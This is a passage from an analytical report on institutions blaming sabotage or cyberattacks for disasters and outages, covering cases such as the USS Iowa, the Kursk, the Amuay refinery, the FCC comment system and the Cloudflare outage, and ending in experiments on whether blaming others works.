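3. The chance of an explosion in a high-speed overram was therefore 0.166 × 0.087, which is about 0.0144, or one in seventy. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, it could be as high as one in sixteen.

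The true figure may be higher, because Sandia counted only one dangerous arrangement of pellets. A single misplaced pellet at the other end of a bag also caused ignition in one of five full-scale tests.

The one-in-seventy figure is the chance of an explosion if the crew rammed the powder at full speed. Nobody knows how likely they were to do that, so the figure is not the probability that the Iowa explosion was an accident. That chance is low, but it is also very rare for a gun captain to blow up his own turret, so anyone judging the case has to compare two improbable explanations. Sandia had shown that the physical evidence for the Navy's explanation was very weak.

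The Navy had ruled out compression of the powder bags as a cause, but its overram tests used wooden pellets with powder only at the ends. On May 24, 1990, the day before Sandia's scientists were to testify to the Senate, bags of real powder ignited in a test. Sandia Lab News' *How Sandia helped clear fallen sailor's name* (2026) places this test at the Navy's weapons center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the Navy was checking Sandia's findings, but the Navy's history credits the test to Sandia. The Navy suspended firing of all its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said GAO's finding would "essentially eviscerate the Navy's conclusion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *GAO's Report to Senate Fails to Back Iowa Blast Theory*.

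#### An apology without an agreed cause

The Navy put Captain Joseph Miceli in charge of the second inquiry. He had been closely involved in the first and had once commanded the center at Crane, where the powder had been stored, so critics objected to the conflict of interest. In July 1991 Miceli reported that he could still find no accidental cause.

He had some serious points. Nobody could explain why the crew would have rammed the powder so far and so fast. Sandia's tests also seemed to require an overram of 24 inches, while the Navy put the actual overram at 21 inches. But Sandia measured gouges left by the rammer's chain and found that the rammer had gone several inches further than the Navy thought. It could not establish the speed, and said only that a high-speed overram was a possible cause.

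On October 17, 1991, Admiral Frank Kelso, who had succeeded Trost, announced that "the exact cause cannot be determined" and offered "sincere regrets" to Hartwig's family. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Apologizes for Tying Sailor to Blast* (1991) quotes him calling the first finding a "qualified opinion" that many people had taken as conclusive. He also defended the first investigation as an honest effort. The Navy withdrew its accusation without accepting Sandia's explanation. By then it had spent $25 million on the two inquiries, and Hartwig's family was suing it for $40 million.

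In practice the Navy took the danger seriously enough to redesign the powder bags to remove the trim layers. Two battleships fired 1,182 rounds without an accident in the Gulf War and the months before it. This does little to settle what happened on the Iowa, because crews who knew about the hazard would have taken more care with the rammer.

### The Kursk, 2000

The Russian nuclear submarine Kursk sank in the Barents Sea on August 12, 2000, during a major naval exercise. All 118 people on board died. Two explosions, a little over two minutes apart, had destroyed the bow, and the second was far larger. The navy did not start a search for more than six hours, and took over 16 hours to find the wreck, which lay 108 meters down. Its rescue craft then failed for days to attach to the escape hatch. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on August 21 and found no one alive. Salvage divers later found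 a note in which an officer had recorded that 23 men survived the explosions.

Within days, senior naval officers and Ilya Klebanov, the deputy prime minister leading the government's inquiry, suggested that the Kursk had collided with a foreign submarine, probably from a NATO country. A collision would have made an enemy responsible, even without deliberate sabotage. It would have spared the navy questions about its own torpedoes, though not about its slow rescue.

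The suggestion that a foreign submarine had hit the Kursk had some basis. American submarines secretly watching the Russian fleet had collided with Russian submarines in the same region in February 1992 and March 1993, and American submarines were also monitoring the exercise in 2000. The United States and Britain denied that any of their submarines had touched the Kursk. Russian officers pointed to dents in its hull and reports of another vessel nearby, but the explosions and the impact with the seabed could also have caused the dents.

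Seismometers in Norway and elsewhere recorded both explosions, and the second was strong enough to have been several torpedo warheads exploding together. Investigators still needed the wreck, because a collision just before the first explosion might have been too weak to register and the recordings could not rule it out. In October 2001 a Dutch salvage group raised most of the submarine after cutting off the shattered bow. The navy recovered parts of the bow the following year.

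In July 2002 Vladimir Ustinov, Russia's prosecutor general, announced that fuel had leaked from a practice torpedo on the submarine Kursk and exploded. The fuel was concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which breaks down into steam and oxygen on contact with many metals and can burst its container. According to the official explanation, a faulty weld caused the leak, and the resulting fire set off between five and seven warheads. Ustinov's investigators found no sign of a collision. The danger was well known abroad because a peroxide torpedo had exploded on the British submarine HMS Sidon in 1955, killing 13 people. Britain gave up the fuel after that accident.

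Ustinov closed the case without charging anyone. In December 2001 President Vladimir Putin had dismissed Vyacheslav Popov, the commander of the Northern Fleet, and several other officers, officially over failings in training. Popov never accepted the torpedo explanation, and in 2021 he told a Russian news agency that a NATO submarine had hit the Kursk. Two decades after the Kursk sank, Russian officials blamed the wartime loss of the cruiser Moskva on an accident rather than an enemy attack.

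### The Amuay refinery, 2012

The Amuay refinery, on Venezuela's northwestern coast, is part of one of the world's largest refining complexes. On the night of August 24, 2012, olefins, a group of flammable gases, began leaking near its storage spheres. The cloud drifted over a wide area for about an hour, according to the engineering group FABIG, and exploded shortly after 1 a.m. The government counted 42 dead and five missing, and more than 150 people were injured. Local business leaders gave an unofficial death toll of more than 95.

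The refinery belonged to the state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA). Rafael Ramírez ran the company as its president, supervised the industry as energy minister and presented the findings about the disaster. A month after the explosion, he said three inquiries were under way and described the leak as massive. Laboratory tests on the metal would show whether a faulty valve or cracks had caused it, according to Argus' *Caracas to study gas leak behind Amuay refinery blast* (2012).

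In August 2013, a year after the explosion, President Nicolás Maduro called it sabotage. The Jamaica Observer's *Maduro says oil refinery explosion was sabotage* (2013) reports his claim that an international investigation had blamed "desperate actors" who hoped a fire would help them defeat his predecessor, Hugo Chávez, in the October 2012 election. Two weeks later Ramírez released a 117-page report alleging that somebody had deliberately loosened bolts on a gas pump, seven of them according to KSL's *Venezuela govt claims sabotage in deadly blast* (2013), an Associated Press report. Ramírez ruled out PDVSA's employees but did not name a suspect. Maduro, with local elections three months away, blamed the political opposition without offering evidence.

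#### Loose bolts and worn seals

Loose bolts would show where the gas got out, but not whether anyone loosened them on purpose, since vibration can work a bolt loose and a repair crew can fail to tighten one. To show intent, PDVSA needed tool marks, an intruder's route into the plant or a witness. Neither Ramírez nor Maduro publicly identified anyone who had touched the pump. Ramírez instead told reporters that he had "the conviction" of outside sabotage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What was behind Venezuela's deadly oil refinery explosion?* (2013).

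Gustavo Benítez, a former head of security at PDVSA, objected that a saboteur would also have had to disable the gas sensors and the systems meant to contain a leak. The objection is reasonable, but a sabotaged pump could have leaked in a plant whose sensors were already broken. PDVSA would then still have had to explain why nobody had fixed them.

By then COENER, a group of Venezuelan engineers, had published a rival explanation. Its *Informe de Investigación sobre la explosión e incendio ocurrido en la Refinería* (2013) concludes that the most probable cause was a failed mechanical seal, the part that stops gas from escaping around a pump's rotating shaft. It points to three pumps at the foot of two storage spheres. One of them had leaked and caught fire on June 30, eight weeks before the disaster, and photographs from the first moments of the August fire show the main flame in the same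 place.

COENER's engineers could not enter the site, and they said that only a laboratory examination of the seal would confirm their theory. They were also not neutral, since the group included former PDVSA employees and complained in its report that the company had become deeply politicized. PDVSA had fired nearly 18,000 workers in 2003 after a strike against Chávez. COENER also relied partly on Benítez, so his doubts and its report are not fully independent.

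The best evidence about maintenance came from people with a financial reason to get it right. In March 2012, five months before the explosion, a consultant completed a safety review of the refining complex for a reinsurer, a company that would share the cost of any large claim. He counted 222 incidents in 2011, including around 100 fires. According to Caracas Chronicles' *There Must be 222 Ways to Leave Your Skin Behind at Amuay* (2012), the complex never investigated 173 of them. COENER quotes other findings from the same review:

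- Corrective work, meaning repairs to things that had already gone wrong, rose from 50 percent of maintenance in 2009 to 67 percent in 2011.
- PDVSA was struggling to get replacement seals for its pumps.
- The reviewer recommended moving the emergency shut-off valves on one of the spheres beside the suspect pumps. Refinery staff told COENER that nobody had installed remotely operated valves on either sphere.

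PDVSA's own annual report showed that Amuay had carried out only two of the eleven maintenance shutdowns planned for 2011. COENER calculated from the company's figures that PDVSA had 6.2 lost-time injuries per million hours worked in 2012, about 12 times the international average.

Most of these documents date from before the explosion, which makes them better evidence than anything PDVSA offered for a plot. Gas leaks were also common at the complex, and PDVSA could not cite a confirmed case of sabotage there. The documents still do not prove that a seal failed on August 24, because a saboteur can also attack a badly maintained refinery.

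The response to the leak was bad, whatever its cause. COENER found that the company discovered the leak about 70 minutes before the explosion, and that nobody sounded an alarm or evacuated the neighborhood. A survivor who had been in custody at the National Guard post beside the refinery said that when he asked about the smell, the guards told him it was normal. Ramírez himself said the gas ignited when Guard troops started their vehicles to leave.

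Both sides thought the gas had come from a pump, so an outside laboratory could have tested their explanations by examining its bolts and seals for wear or tool marks. PDVSA held the parts and had its own tests done, but no independent inquiry ever checked them. COENER asked for independent safety audits and for the trial of whoever was responsible. Maduro and Ramírez continued to claim it was sabotage.

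### The Indore–Patna Express, 2016

Early on November 20, 2016, fourteen coaches of the Indore–Patna Express derailed near Kanpur, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. About 150 people died. The government-owned railways suspended several officials within days, and early suspicion fell on a fractured rail.

By January 2017, police in the neighboring state of Bihar had arrested three men over a bomb found on a railway line there the previous autumn. That month they said one of the men had linked the group to the Kanpur derailment, and that the orders came from a man with ties to Pakistan's intelligence service. The railway minister, Suresh Prabhu, then asked for an inquiry by the National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counterterrorism police. In February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told an election rally in Uttar Pradesh that people across the border had plotted the derailment.

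The bomb in Bihar was real, so the police had good reason to look for others. But it was on another line, and the main link to Kanpur was what a suspect had reportedly said in custody. Indian courts generally do not accept confessions made to the police as evidence, because officers may have forced them. An explosion strong enough to derail an express train would normally leave residue and a distinctive break in the rail, but railway police in Uttar Pradesh reportedly found no trace of explosives and thought worn track was to blame.

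Indian newspapers reported in 2018 that the NIA would not file charges over the derailment, having found no evidence of sabotage. The Commissioner of Railway Safety, who investigates serious accidents and answers to the civil aviation ministry rather than to the railways, reportedly traced it to a mechanical defect in the coaches. The police had suspected worn track. Neither explanation involves a bomb, though the exact fault may still be open to argument.

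No minister ever announced that the suspicion of a Pakistani plot had been mistaken. After an even deadlier railway accident in June 2023, the opposition leader Mallikarjun Kharge complained to Modi in a letter that the country still did not know who was responsible for the deaths near Kanpur. The government had given the most prominent investigation to the NIA, a counterterrorism agency that was unlikely ever to blame the railways. Such an agency can look for a plot and drop the case if it finds none, but its job doesn't include finding out who neglected a coach or a stretch of track.

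### What made correction possible

Congress could make the Navy cooperate. It controlled the Navy's budget, could question admirals in public and had its own auditors, who could hire a laboratory. Opposition lawmakers in Venezuela set up a commission on Amuay, but they had no comparable power over PDVSA and had to rely on leaked and published documents.

Physical evidence mattered as much as legal power. The Navy had thrown damaged parts of the turret overboard and failed to record where the bodies lay, but the shells survived and disproved most of the case for a bomb. Raising the Kursk allowed Russian prosecutors to look for signs of a collision. In both cases the evidence could have supported the accusation, so its failure to do so was informative. PDVSA avoided the risk of being contradicted by such evidence by not letting outsiders examine the pump.

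The Kursk case shows that a state can also correct itself. Ustinov worked for the same government whose officials had blamed NATO, and no parliament or foreign laboratory forced him to reach his conclusion. But seismologists abroad had already published their recordings, so the claim of a collision would have been hard to defend outside Russia. Dropping the story also did the government little harm, since Ustinov held nobody criminally responsible for the torpedo.

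Refuting a claim of sabotage was easier than proving what had happened instead. Sandia showed that the residue on the Iowa was not evidence of a bomb, but the explosion had destroyed the evidence that might have revealed how fast the rammer was moving. The Navy could therefore apologize to Hartwig's family and still say that it had found no plausible accident. The Navy was right to withdraw the accusation, because accusing Hartwig required evidence against him, whether or not anyone had a better explanation.

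The table applies the five questions from the start of the report to each case.

| Question | USS Iowa | Kursk | Amuay | Indore–Patna Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the claim first appear? | In press leaks within weeks; officially after almost five months | Within days | After a year | After about two months, following arrests in another case |
| What did the claimant stand to lose? | The battleship program and senior officers' reputations | Confidence in the navy's weapons and commanders | PDVSA's reputation and the government's standing before elections | The railways' safety record, during a state election |
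| What evidence did it offer? | Residue on a shell, an overextended rammer and a psychological profile | Hull damage and the presence of foreign submarines | Seven loose bolts | A suspect's reported statement in custody and a bomb on another line |
| Who checked it? | Sandia, for GAO and Congress | Russian prosecutors, with the raised wreck; foreign seismologists | Outside engineers without access to the site | The NIA and the railway safety commissioner |
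| Did the claimant change position? | Yes, after two years, but it never accepted that an accident was the cause | The government did; Popov did not | No | The NIA filed no charges; ministers made no public correction |

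## Outages blamed on cyberattacks and later audited

Servers record the requests they receive, and those logs usually survive an outage, so computer outages should be easier to audit than explosions. But the organization claiming it was attacked usually holds the logs. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack is especially hard for outsiders to confirm, because a website overloaded by attackers fails in much the same way as one overloaded by ordinary visitors.

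### Why an overloaded system can look like one under attack

A web server can handle only so many requests at once. Further requests wait in a queue, and when the queue is full, the server rejects new ones. This happens whether the requests come from hijacked machines or from a flash crowd, which is a sudden burst of real visitors, such as people who have just heard about the site on television. Both kinds of traffic come from many places at once.

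A failing site also creates some of its own traffic, since people reload pages that won't open, and a badly designed site may generate several requests for every click. A fault inside the system can cause errors without any extra traffic. If the fault is intermittent, the errors arrive in waves, as they might in an attack.

The logs can help to tell these situations apart:

| What to check | More typical of a crowd or a fault | More typical of an attack |
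|---|---|---|
| Timing | Traffic rises just after a broadcast, post or deadline | Many machines start and stop together for no public reason |
| Requests | Varied, and many visitors finish what they came to do | Identical requests, repeated many times |
| Sources | Homes and phones in places where the users live | Rented servers or hijacked devices |
| Internal changes | Somebody altered the system shortly before it failed | Undoing recent changes makes no difference |

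None of these signs is conclusive. An attacker can imitate ordinary browsers or strike during a popular event. A rented server may be running a program that submits real people's comments in bulk. According to a TechTarget article, a site can react exactly as it would to a DDoS attack when such a program and a large crowd use it at the same time, even though nobody meant to shut it down.

### The FCC's comment system, 2017

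In April 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and invited the public to comment online. The rules stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others. At about 11 p.m. on May 7, the comedian John Oliver urged viewers of his HBO program to object. Traffic to the comment system jumped within half an hour, and by early morning people could not use it. Traffic rose 3,116 percent from May 7 to May 8, according to *Information Security* (2020), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress.

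In an FCC statement that afternoon, the agency's chief information officer, David Bray, blamed multiple DDoS attacks by "external actors" who had not been trying to file comments. In *Chairman Pai statement on OIG report on FCC comment system* (2018), the agency's chairman, Ajit Pai, wrote that his chief of staff had asked Bray that morning whether a lot of people might simply be commenting at once, and that Bray had replied that he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders were deliberately tying up the server.

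Security experts doubted this within days. John Bambenek of Fidelis Cybersecurity said his firm's sensors showed no sign of an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Was the recent flood of traffic to FCC’s website actually a DDoS*. He thought the traffic came from people responding to Oliver and to posts on Reddit.

Bray had some evidence. In a later post, excerpted in the Benton Institute's *FCC's Former-CIO Responds to DDoS Attack Claims*, he wrote that the interface programs use to submit comments was receiving 35,000 requests a minute. The public had filed only 90,000 comments in the first half of the day, so he suspected that something automated was using up the system's capacity.

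The ratio was a good reason to investigate, but a weak system under strain could also have produced it. In June the FCC's technicians removed redundant steps from how the system handled requests. They also found that it became unstable with only 500 simulated users. By December it could handle more than 3,000. GAO notes that the system broke down on May 8, when about 249,000 comments came in, but that the improved system accepted at least 1.4 million on July 12 without failing.

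The FCC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, opened a full investigation in June 2017 and published the results on August 7, 2018. Traffic spiked when Oliver's program tweeted a link to the comment page and when it put the episode on YouTube, according to Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened* (2018). The investigators looked for signs of coordination, namely identical requests, identical browser labels and large simultaneous waves, and found none. They could not entirely rule out a few individual attempted attacks, but these would have been tiny compared with the genuine traffic. They concluded that a sudden rush of real visitors and the system's own design faults probably caused the outage.

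The Benton Institute's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks* (2018) records that FCC managers had also known Oliver might cover the proposal. They had not told the technical staff.

#### What the FCC told Congress

In a letter dated June 15, 2017, Pai told Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz that a "cyber-based attack" had disrupted the system. He enclosed answers that he said Bray had prepared, which described a "non-traditional DDoS attack" by automated programs. Five days later, the FCC's head of information security, Leo Wong, told the investigators that nobody had written up the analysis behind Bray's public statement. Wong thought "preliminary assessment" was a better term than "analysis", according to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* (2018). Staff had counted the requests, seen that many did not lead to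 comments, and traced them to cloud providers.

On July 21 Pai sent similar letters to members of the House of Representatives. In the enclosed answers, the FCC (2017) wrote that it had consulted the FBI and that "it was agreed" the event was not a "significant cyber incident" under a presidential directive. The FCC said this was why it had not called in the Department of Homeland Security's response team. Two FBI employees told the inspector general that the directive had never come up and that the bureau does not classify attacks that way, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*.

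When the House members asked for forensic findings, the FCC answered that the investigation was still going on. Despite the earlier claim of 99.9 percent certainty, the agency's technical staff concluded in a late July assessment that they did not have enough information or the right tools to say whether anyone had acted with malicious intent.

The agency's conduct also didn't fit its story. It never internally classified the event as a security incident or prepared any of the documents its procedures required after one. Officials who believed that criminals had attacked a federal system would normally have done both. Carelessness could also explain the lapse, though the officials were describing the event to Congress as an attack.

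#### The referral and the chairman's defense

The investigation turned to false statements because the inspector general suspected that three officials had broken the law in what they told Congress. His office referred the case to federal prosecutors on January 4, 2018, by GAO's account, although Gizmodo gives the date as December. In June, the prosecutors declined to bring charges, according to FedScoop's *FCC’s IG, Pai slam ex-CIO Bray for ‘inaccurate information’* (2018). The statements could still have been false, since lying to Congress is a crime only if the speaker knows that the statement is false. The inspector general wrote that the cyberattack claim was "at best" a rush to judgment.

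Pai issued a statement the day before the findings appeared. He blamed the "former Chief Information Officer", noted that the previous administration had hired him, and said that Bray's staff had been afraid to disagree with him. Bray had left the agency in 2017. A friend said on his behalf that the investigators had never contacted him, a serious gap in an inquiry that depended heavily on what he had known and believed.

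Bray had made the claim and insisted on it, so he was more than a scapegoat. According to FedScoop, he also told reporters that a 2014 crash, after an earlier Oliver segment, had been an attack. He had previously blamed that crash on outdated systems that he wanted to replace. But Pai had signed the letters to Congress. Nextgov's *FCC chairman* (2018) reports that he testified on August 16, 2018, that on the first morning he had assumed Oliver's viewers had overwhelmed the site. He said he had then relied on Bray, and had kept quiet after January 2018 because the inspector general asked him to.

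This explains only the last seven of the 15 months of silence. The claim suited both men because Bray was responsible for the system and Pai was trying to repeal rules that Oliver's viewers wanted to keep. The findings don't show that either man knew in May 2017 that the claim was false. The FCC voted for the repeal that December, eight months before anyone officially corrected the account of what had happened to the public's comments.

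### The Australian census, 2016

Australia ran its 2016 census mainly online. On the evening of August 9, as millions of households were filling in the form, the Australian Bureau of Statistics took the website down for two days. The bureau said that "malicious" attackers overseas had sabotaged the census, according to CircleID's *Australia’s First Online Census Halted Due to Multiple DDoS Attacks* (2016).

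There had been real attacks. Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census*, the report of a Senate inquiry, records two that morning. In the evening another attack arrived, and the defenses failed one after another:

1. A supplier called Nextgen was supposed to block traffic from abroad, but may have set up the block incorrectly, as Lifehacker Australia reported from a Senate hearing.
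2. IBM, which ran the website for the ABS, restarted a router, and it didn't come back on. IBM had never tested what would happen if it switched the router off and on again, according to The Register (2016).
3. A monitoring system then raised a false alarm that data was leaving the site, and the ABS shut everything down.

Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's special adviser on cybersecurity, wrote the official review, which the government released on November 24. He thought the ABS had been right to close the census site once it feared data theft, but he described the attacks as relatively small and said they should never have brought the site down. The ABS had taken IBM's word that the protections worked and had not hired anyone else to test them, according to techpartner.news' *ABS should split from IBM after Census fail, says PM's cybersecurity adviser*.

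By the time of the Senate inquiry, the ABS had changed its account. Its submission called the attacks "not unusual" and "anticipated" and blamed IBM for failing to withstand them (techpartner.news, *ABS blames IBM for Census fail in damning report*). IBM blamed the internet providers it had hired. IBM later apologized and reached a confidential settlement with the government, according to the Australian Treasury's *Statement on the MacGibbon Review* (2016).

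The bureau's first explanation was therefore true but badly incomplete. As at Bhopal, much of the harm came from the failure of safeguards that should have coped with the triggering event, whoever caused it. MacGibbon was not an ideal judge, because he was reviewing his own diagnosis: the day after the failure, he had publicly attributed it to a denial-of-service attack. But his criticism of the ABS and IBM is more credible because it qualified his own earlier account.

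MacGibbon also told reporters on August 10 that a denial of service "is not a breach" and "not designed to take data". The FCC similarly assured House members that nobody had broken into its network. A DDoS attack is convenient to blame partly because S, the harm from a believed attack in the decision rule, is small when no data has gone missing and no attacker got inside.

### X and Elon Musk, 2024 and 2025

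Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, was due to interview Donald Trump live on its audio service on August 12, 2024. Many listeners could not get in, and the event started about 40 minutes late. Musk wrote almost at once that there appeared to be "a massive DDoS attack on X", according to The Stack's *Musk blames DDoS attack for delaying his X-based sitdown with Trump* (2024). Trump attributed the trouble to too many people wanting to listen.

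Nobody outside X confirmed an attack. ABC News' *Musk's interview with Trump marred by technical glitches* reported that the rest of the platform seemed to be working normally. According to TechSpot (2024), a source at X told The Verge there had been no attack, and another employee thought it 99 percent likely that Musk was lying. The same audio service had failed in 2023 when Ron DeSantis used it to launch his presidential campaign, and Musk said then that the crowd was melting the servers.

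Overload is the more likely explanation, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The employees were anonymous, and attackers could have targeted only the audio service, leaving the rest of X running. Musk said that X had tested the system that day with 8 million simultaneous listeners, while about 1.2 million were listening at 9:20 p.m. If he was right about the test, the system should have been able to handle the audience, although a test may not reproduce the effect of everyone trying to join in the same minute. X has not published its traffic logs, which could settle the question.

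*Whats worse for a company* (2024), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, asks why a company would apparently claim an attack to avoid admitting a technical fault, when admitting a hack would seem more embarrassing. One answer is the low S of a DDoS attack. Another is that Musk used the alleged attack to say that people opposed to Trump were trying to silence him, a claim that a server failure could not have supported.

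X suffered a series of outages on March 10, 2025, and tens of thousands of users reported problems, according to *Musk blames ‘massive cyberattack’ for series of outages on X* (Capel and Stone, 2025). Musk again blamed a "massive cyberattack", this time by a large, coordinated group or a country.

On that occasion there was outside evidence of an attack. Bloomberg Law's *X's Attackers Hit Servers Faulted for Lacking Key Protection* (2025) reports that Jérôme Meyer, a researcher at the network equipment company Nokia, tracked a DDoS attack on X. Analysts also said that the attackers had reached servers that X had not shielded properly. If so, that was "a fundamental security oversight", as David Mound of SecurityScorecard put it in Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on X Hit Servers Faulted for Lacking Key Protection* (2025).

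The attacker's identity is still disputed. The activist hacking group Dark Storm claimed responsibility (Alger, 2025, *Cyber experts discuss possible cyberattack against X*), but such groups gain publicity from claiming attacks whether or not they carried them out. Musk told Fox Business that the traffic came from internet addresses in the area of Ukraine. In a DDoS attack, these addresses mostly show where the hijacked machines are, and the person controlling them could be anywhere.

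Musk made a doubtful claim in 2024 and another claim seven months later. Anyone who dismissed the second because of the first would have been wrong about the attack, though right to question what he said about a country.

### Cloudflare's own mistake, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and protects them from DDoS attacks. On November 18, 2025, its network began returning errors, and many sites went down, including ChatGPT. The same day, chief executive Prince published a detailed explanation, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), which he began by stating that no attack of any kind was to blame.

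At 11:05 a.m. UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed who could see certain parts of a database. A program used that database to build a list of traits for recognizing automated visitors, and the change caused it to add duplicate entries. The software that handled customers' traffic could accept no more than 200 traits, and it crashed when it received the longer list.

The outage looked like an attack. The program rebuilt the list every five minutes, and while the change was spreading through the database, some lists came out right and others wrong. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. In an internal chat, they wondered whether the recent series of very large DDoS attacks was continuing.

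The change at 11:05 a.m. turned out to be the important clue, but they first tried limiting traffic. By 1:37 p.m., a little over two hours after customers first saw errors, they were confident that the list was causing them. At 2:30 they installed an old version of it, and most traffic recovered.

Prince apologized and called it the company's worst outage since 2019. No outside body audited his account, but he explained the faulty query in enough detail for other engineers to judge whether it made sense. Cloudflare also had less reason than most companies to blame an attack, because it sells protection, like the bank vault company in the discussion of the decision rule. After another outage of about 25 minutes on December 5, Cloudflare again said it had caused the failure itself.

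### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

Shortly after 12:30 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds. The blackout affected some 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, and Spain needed 16 hours to restore supply. It was reasonable to investigate a coordinated attack because so many power plants had dropped out at almost the same time. Spain's grid operator said the next day that it had found no sign of an attack, but the government did not rule one out.

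The government had a reason to hope that saboteurs had caused the blackout. As Maturana and Blackburn (2026) note, the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, and sabotage would have removed those doubts. But on June 17 the government's own committee ruled out a cyberattack on the grid operator, the control centers or the power plants. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the committee had examined hundreds of gigabytes of data, and it partly blamed the grid operator's planning.

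A European panel of 49 experts, chaired by two specialists from grid operators that the blackout had not affected, spent longer on the causes. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the panel's final report on March 20, 2026. The panel traced the collapse to oscillations in the grid, poor voltage control and sudden drops in the output of some plants. As the voltage rose, power stations disconnected, and each loss helped to push the voltage higher and trip the next station. A chain reaction like this can knock out distant plants almost at once without anyone coordinating it.

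### How long the corrections took

| Case | Who suspected or alleged an attack | Who settled or tested it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Its engineers, internally | Cloudflare | About two hours; published the same day |
| X, March 2025 | Musk | Outside researchers, who confirmed an attack but not the attacker | One day |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | The Spanish government, as one possibility | A government committee, then a European panel | Seven weeks to rule out an attack; almost eleven months for the final report |
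| Australian census, 2016 | The ABS | MacGibbon and a Senate inquiry | Three and a half months |
| FCC, 2017 | Bray, then Pai | The FCC's inspector general | Fifteen months |
| X, August 2024 | Musk | Nobody with access to the logs | Never settled |

Part of the difference is technical. Cloudflare could not restore its network until its engineers found the real fault, because limiting traffic does not fix a list that is too long. The FCC restored its comment system by adding capacity, which helps against both a crowd and an attack. It could do this without finding out which it had faced, so a mistaken diagnosis did it no practical harm.

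Checking these claims depended on access to records. The FCC's inspector general could read the agency's internal emails and began asking questions within days of the outage, but he published his findings only after prosecutors had declined the case. In March 2025, Meyer could see the attack on X from outside because so much hostile traffic had to cross other companies' networks. An overloaded server leaves little evidence outside the company, so a private company that falsely blames an attack is more likely to be exposed by its own employees than by researchers like Meyer.

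## Experiments and statistics on whether blaming others works

Audits of the FCC and the Australian census established what had gone wrong with each website. They could not show whether blaming an attack had helped either agency, because nobody knows how the public would have reacted to a plain admission. Researchers can test this in experiments by giving randomly chosen groups the same account of a failure, each with a different statement from the organization, and comparing their opinions. Most of this research concerns companies that blame an employee or a supplier, so it bears on sabotage only indirectly.

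### Which crises people blame on the organization

The communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, which has guided much of this work. It holds that an organization's reputation suffers more the more responsible people think it was, and that managers should choose their response accordingly. Coombs sorts crises into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Blame on the organization |
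|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disasters, workplace violence, product tampering, false rumors | Very weak |
| Accidental | Accidents and defective products caused by a technical fault | Weak |
| Intentional | Accidents caused by human error, misconduct by managers | Very strong |

Sabotage by an outsider belongs in the victim group, along with product tampering. The "intentional" group has a misleading name, since it includes accidents caused by careless staff, and later researchers usually call it "preventable".

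The ranking suggests that the people with most to gain from blaming a saboteur are those who would otherwise be blamed most. If the public would see the burst pipe at the chemical plant as a technical fault, the owner would get little blame anyway, and blaming an intruder would reduce it only slightly. If the public would see bad maintenance, blaming an intruder would move the event from the group that draws the most blame to the group that draws the least.

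Coombs adds two conditions that make it harder to blame others successfully. An organization with a history of similar crises, or a reputation for treating people badly, suffers about as much from a victim crisis as others do from an accident. And when people hear competing explanations, they tend to believe the source they find most credible, which may be a newspaper rather than the company.

An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Patrick Vyncke tested the theory in 2010 on 316 people, using three types of crisis and three types of response. Preventable crises did the most damage to the company's reputation, as predicted. But matching the response to the type of crisis made no clear difference, and apologizing or offering compensation worked best overall.

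Research on a real disaster gave the matching idea more support. The cruise ship Costa Concordia hit rocks off the Italian coast in January 2012, and 32 people died. *Company post-crisis communication strategies and the psychological mechanism underlying consumer reactions* (2015) reports two studies of consumers' reactions to the wreck. People responded more favorably to the company when it confessed to a preventable crisis. The ranking of blame therefore looks sounder than the advice Coombs bases on it.

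### Blaming an employee or a supplier

Paolo Antonetti and Ilaria Baghi, who study marketing, have run the most relevant series of experiments. In *When Blame-Giving Crisis Communications are Persuasive* (2019), they describe four in which a company blamed an employee or a supplier for wrongdoing. Blaming could make the company look more ethical than apologizing or saying nothing, and people then intended to say fewer bad things about it to others. This depended on three conditions:

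- A credible third party had identified who was responsible.
- The company gave vivid, detailed information about the culprit.
- People had no particular reason to doubt the company's honesty.

To test the last condition, Antonetti and Baghi had some participants read an article about a semiconductor maker that had fabricated its accounts. Its chief executive had boasted that profits were rising when they had fallen by about $37 million over the year. Other participants read about a new Volkswagen design. Suspicious participants saw the blaming message as manipulative, and it backfired. If reading about one dishonest firm can do this, a company that had recently misled the public itself would presumably find it even harder to blame someone else convincingly.

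In *Who can afford to blame?*, Baghi and Antonetti (2024) studied which companies people believe. They ran four experiments with 1,736 Americans recruited online. Each person read about a fictional company, then read a news report about a scandal involving it. The report ended with the company either apologizing or blaming somebody else. The scandals were child labor at a chocolate maker's supplier, corruption by a senior buyer at a sports retailer, and apple juice that a supplier had contaminated.

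Participants rated how ethical the company was from 1 to 7. The last column below gives the effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A plus sign means blaming worked better than apologizing.

| Experiment | Company | After an apology | After blaming | *d* |
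|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (422 people) | Large chocolate maker | 3.55 | 2.82 | −0.48 |
| 1 | Small chocolate maker | 3.86 | 4.28 | +0.25 |
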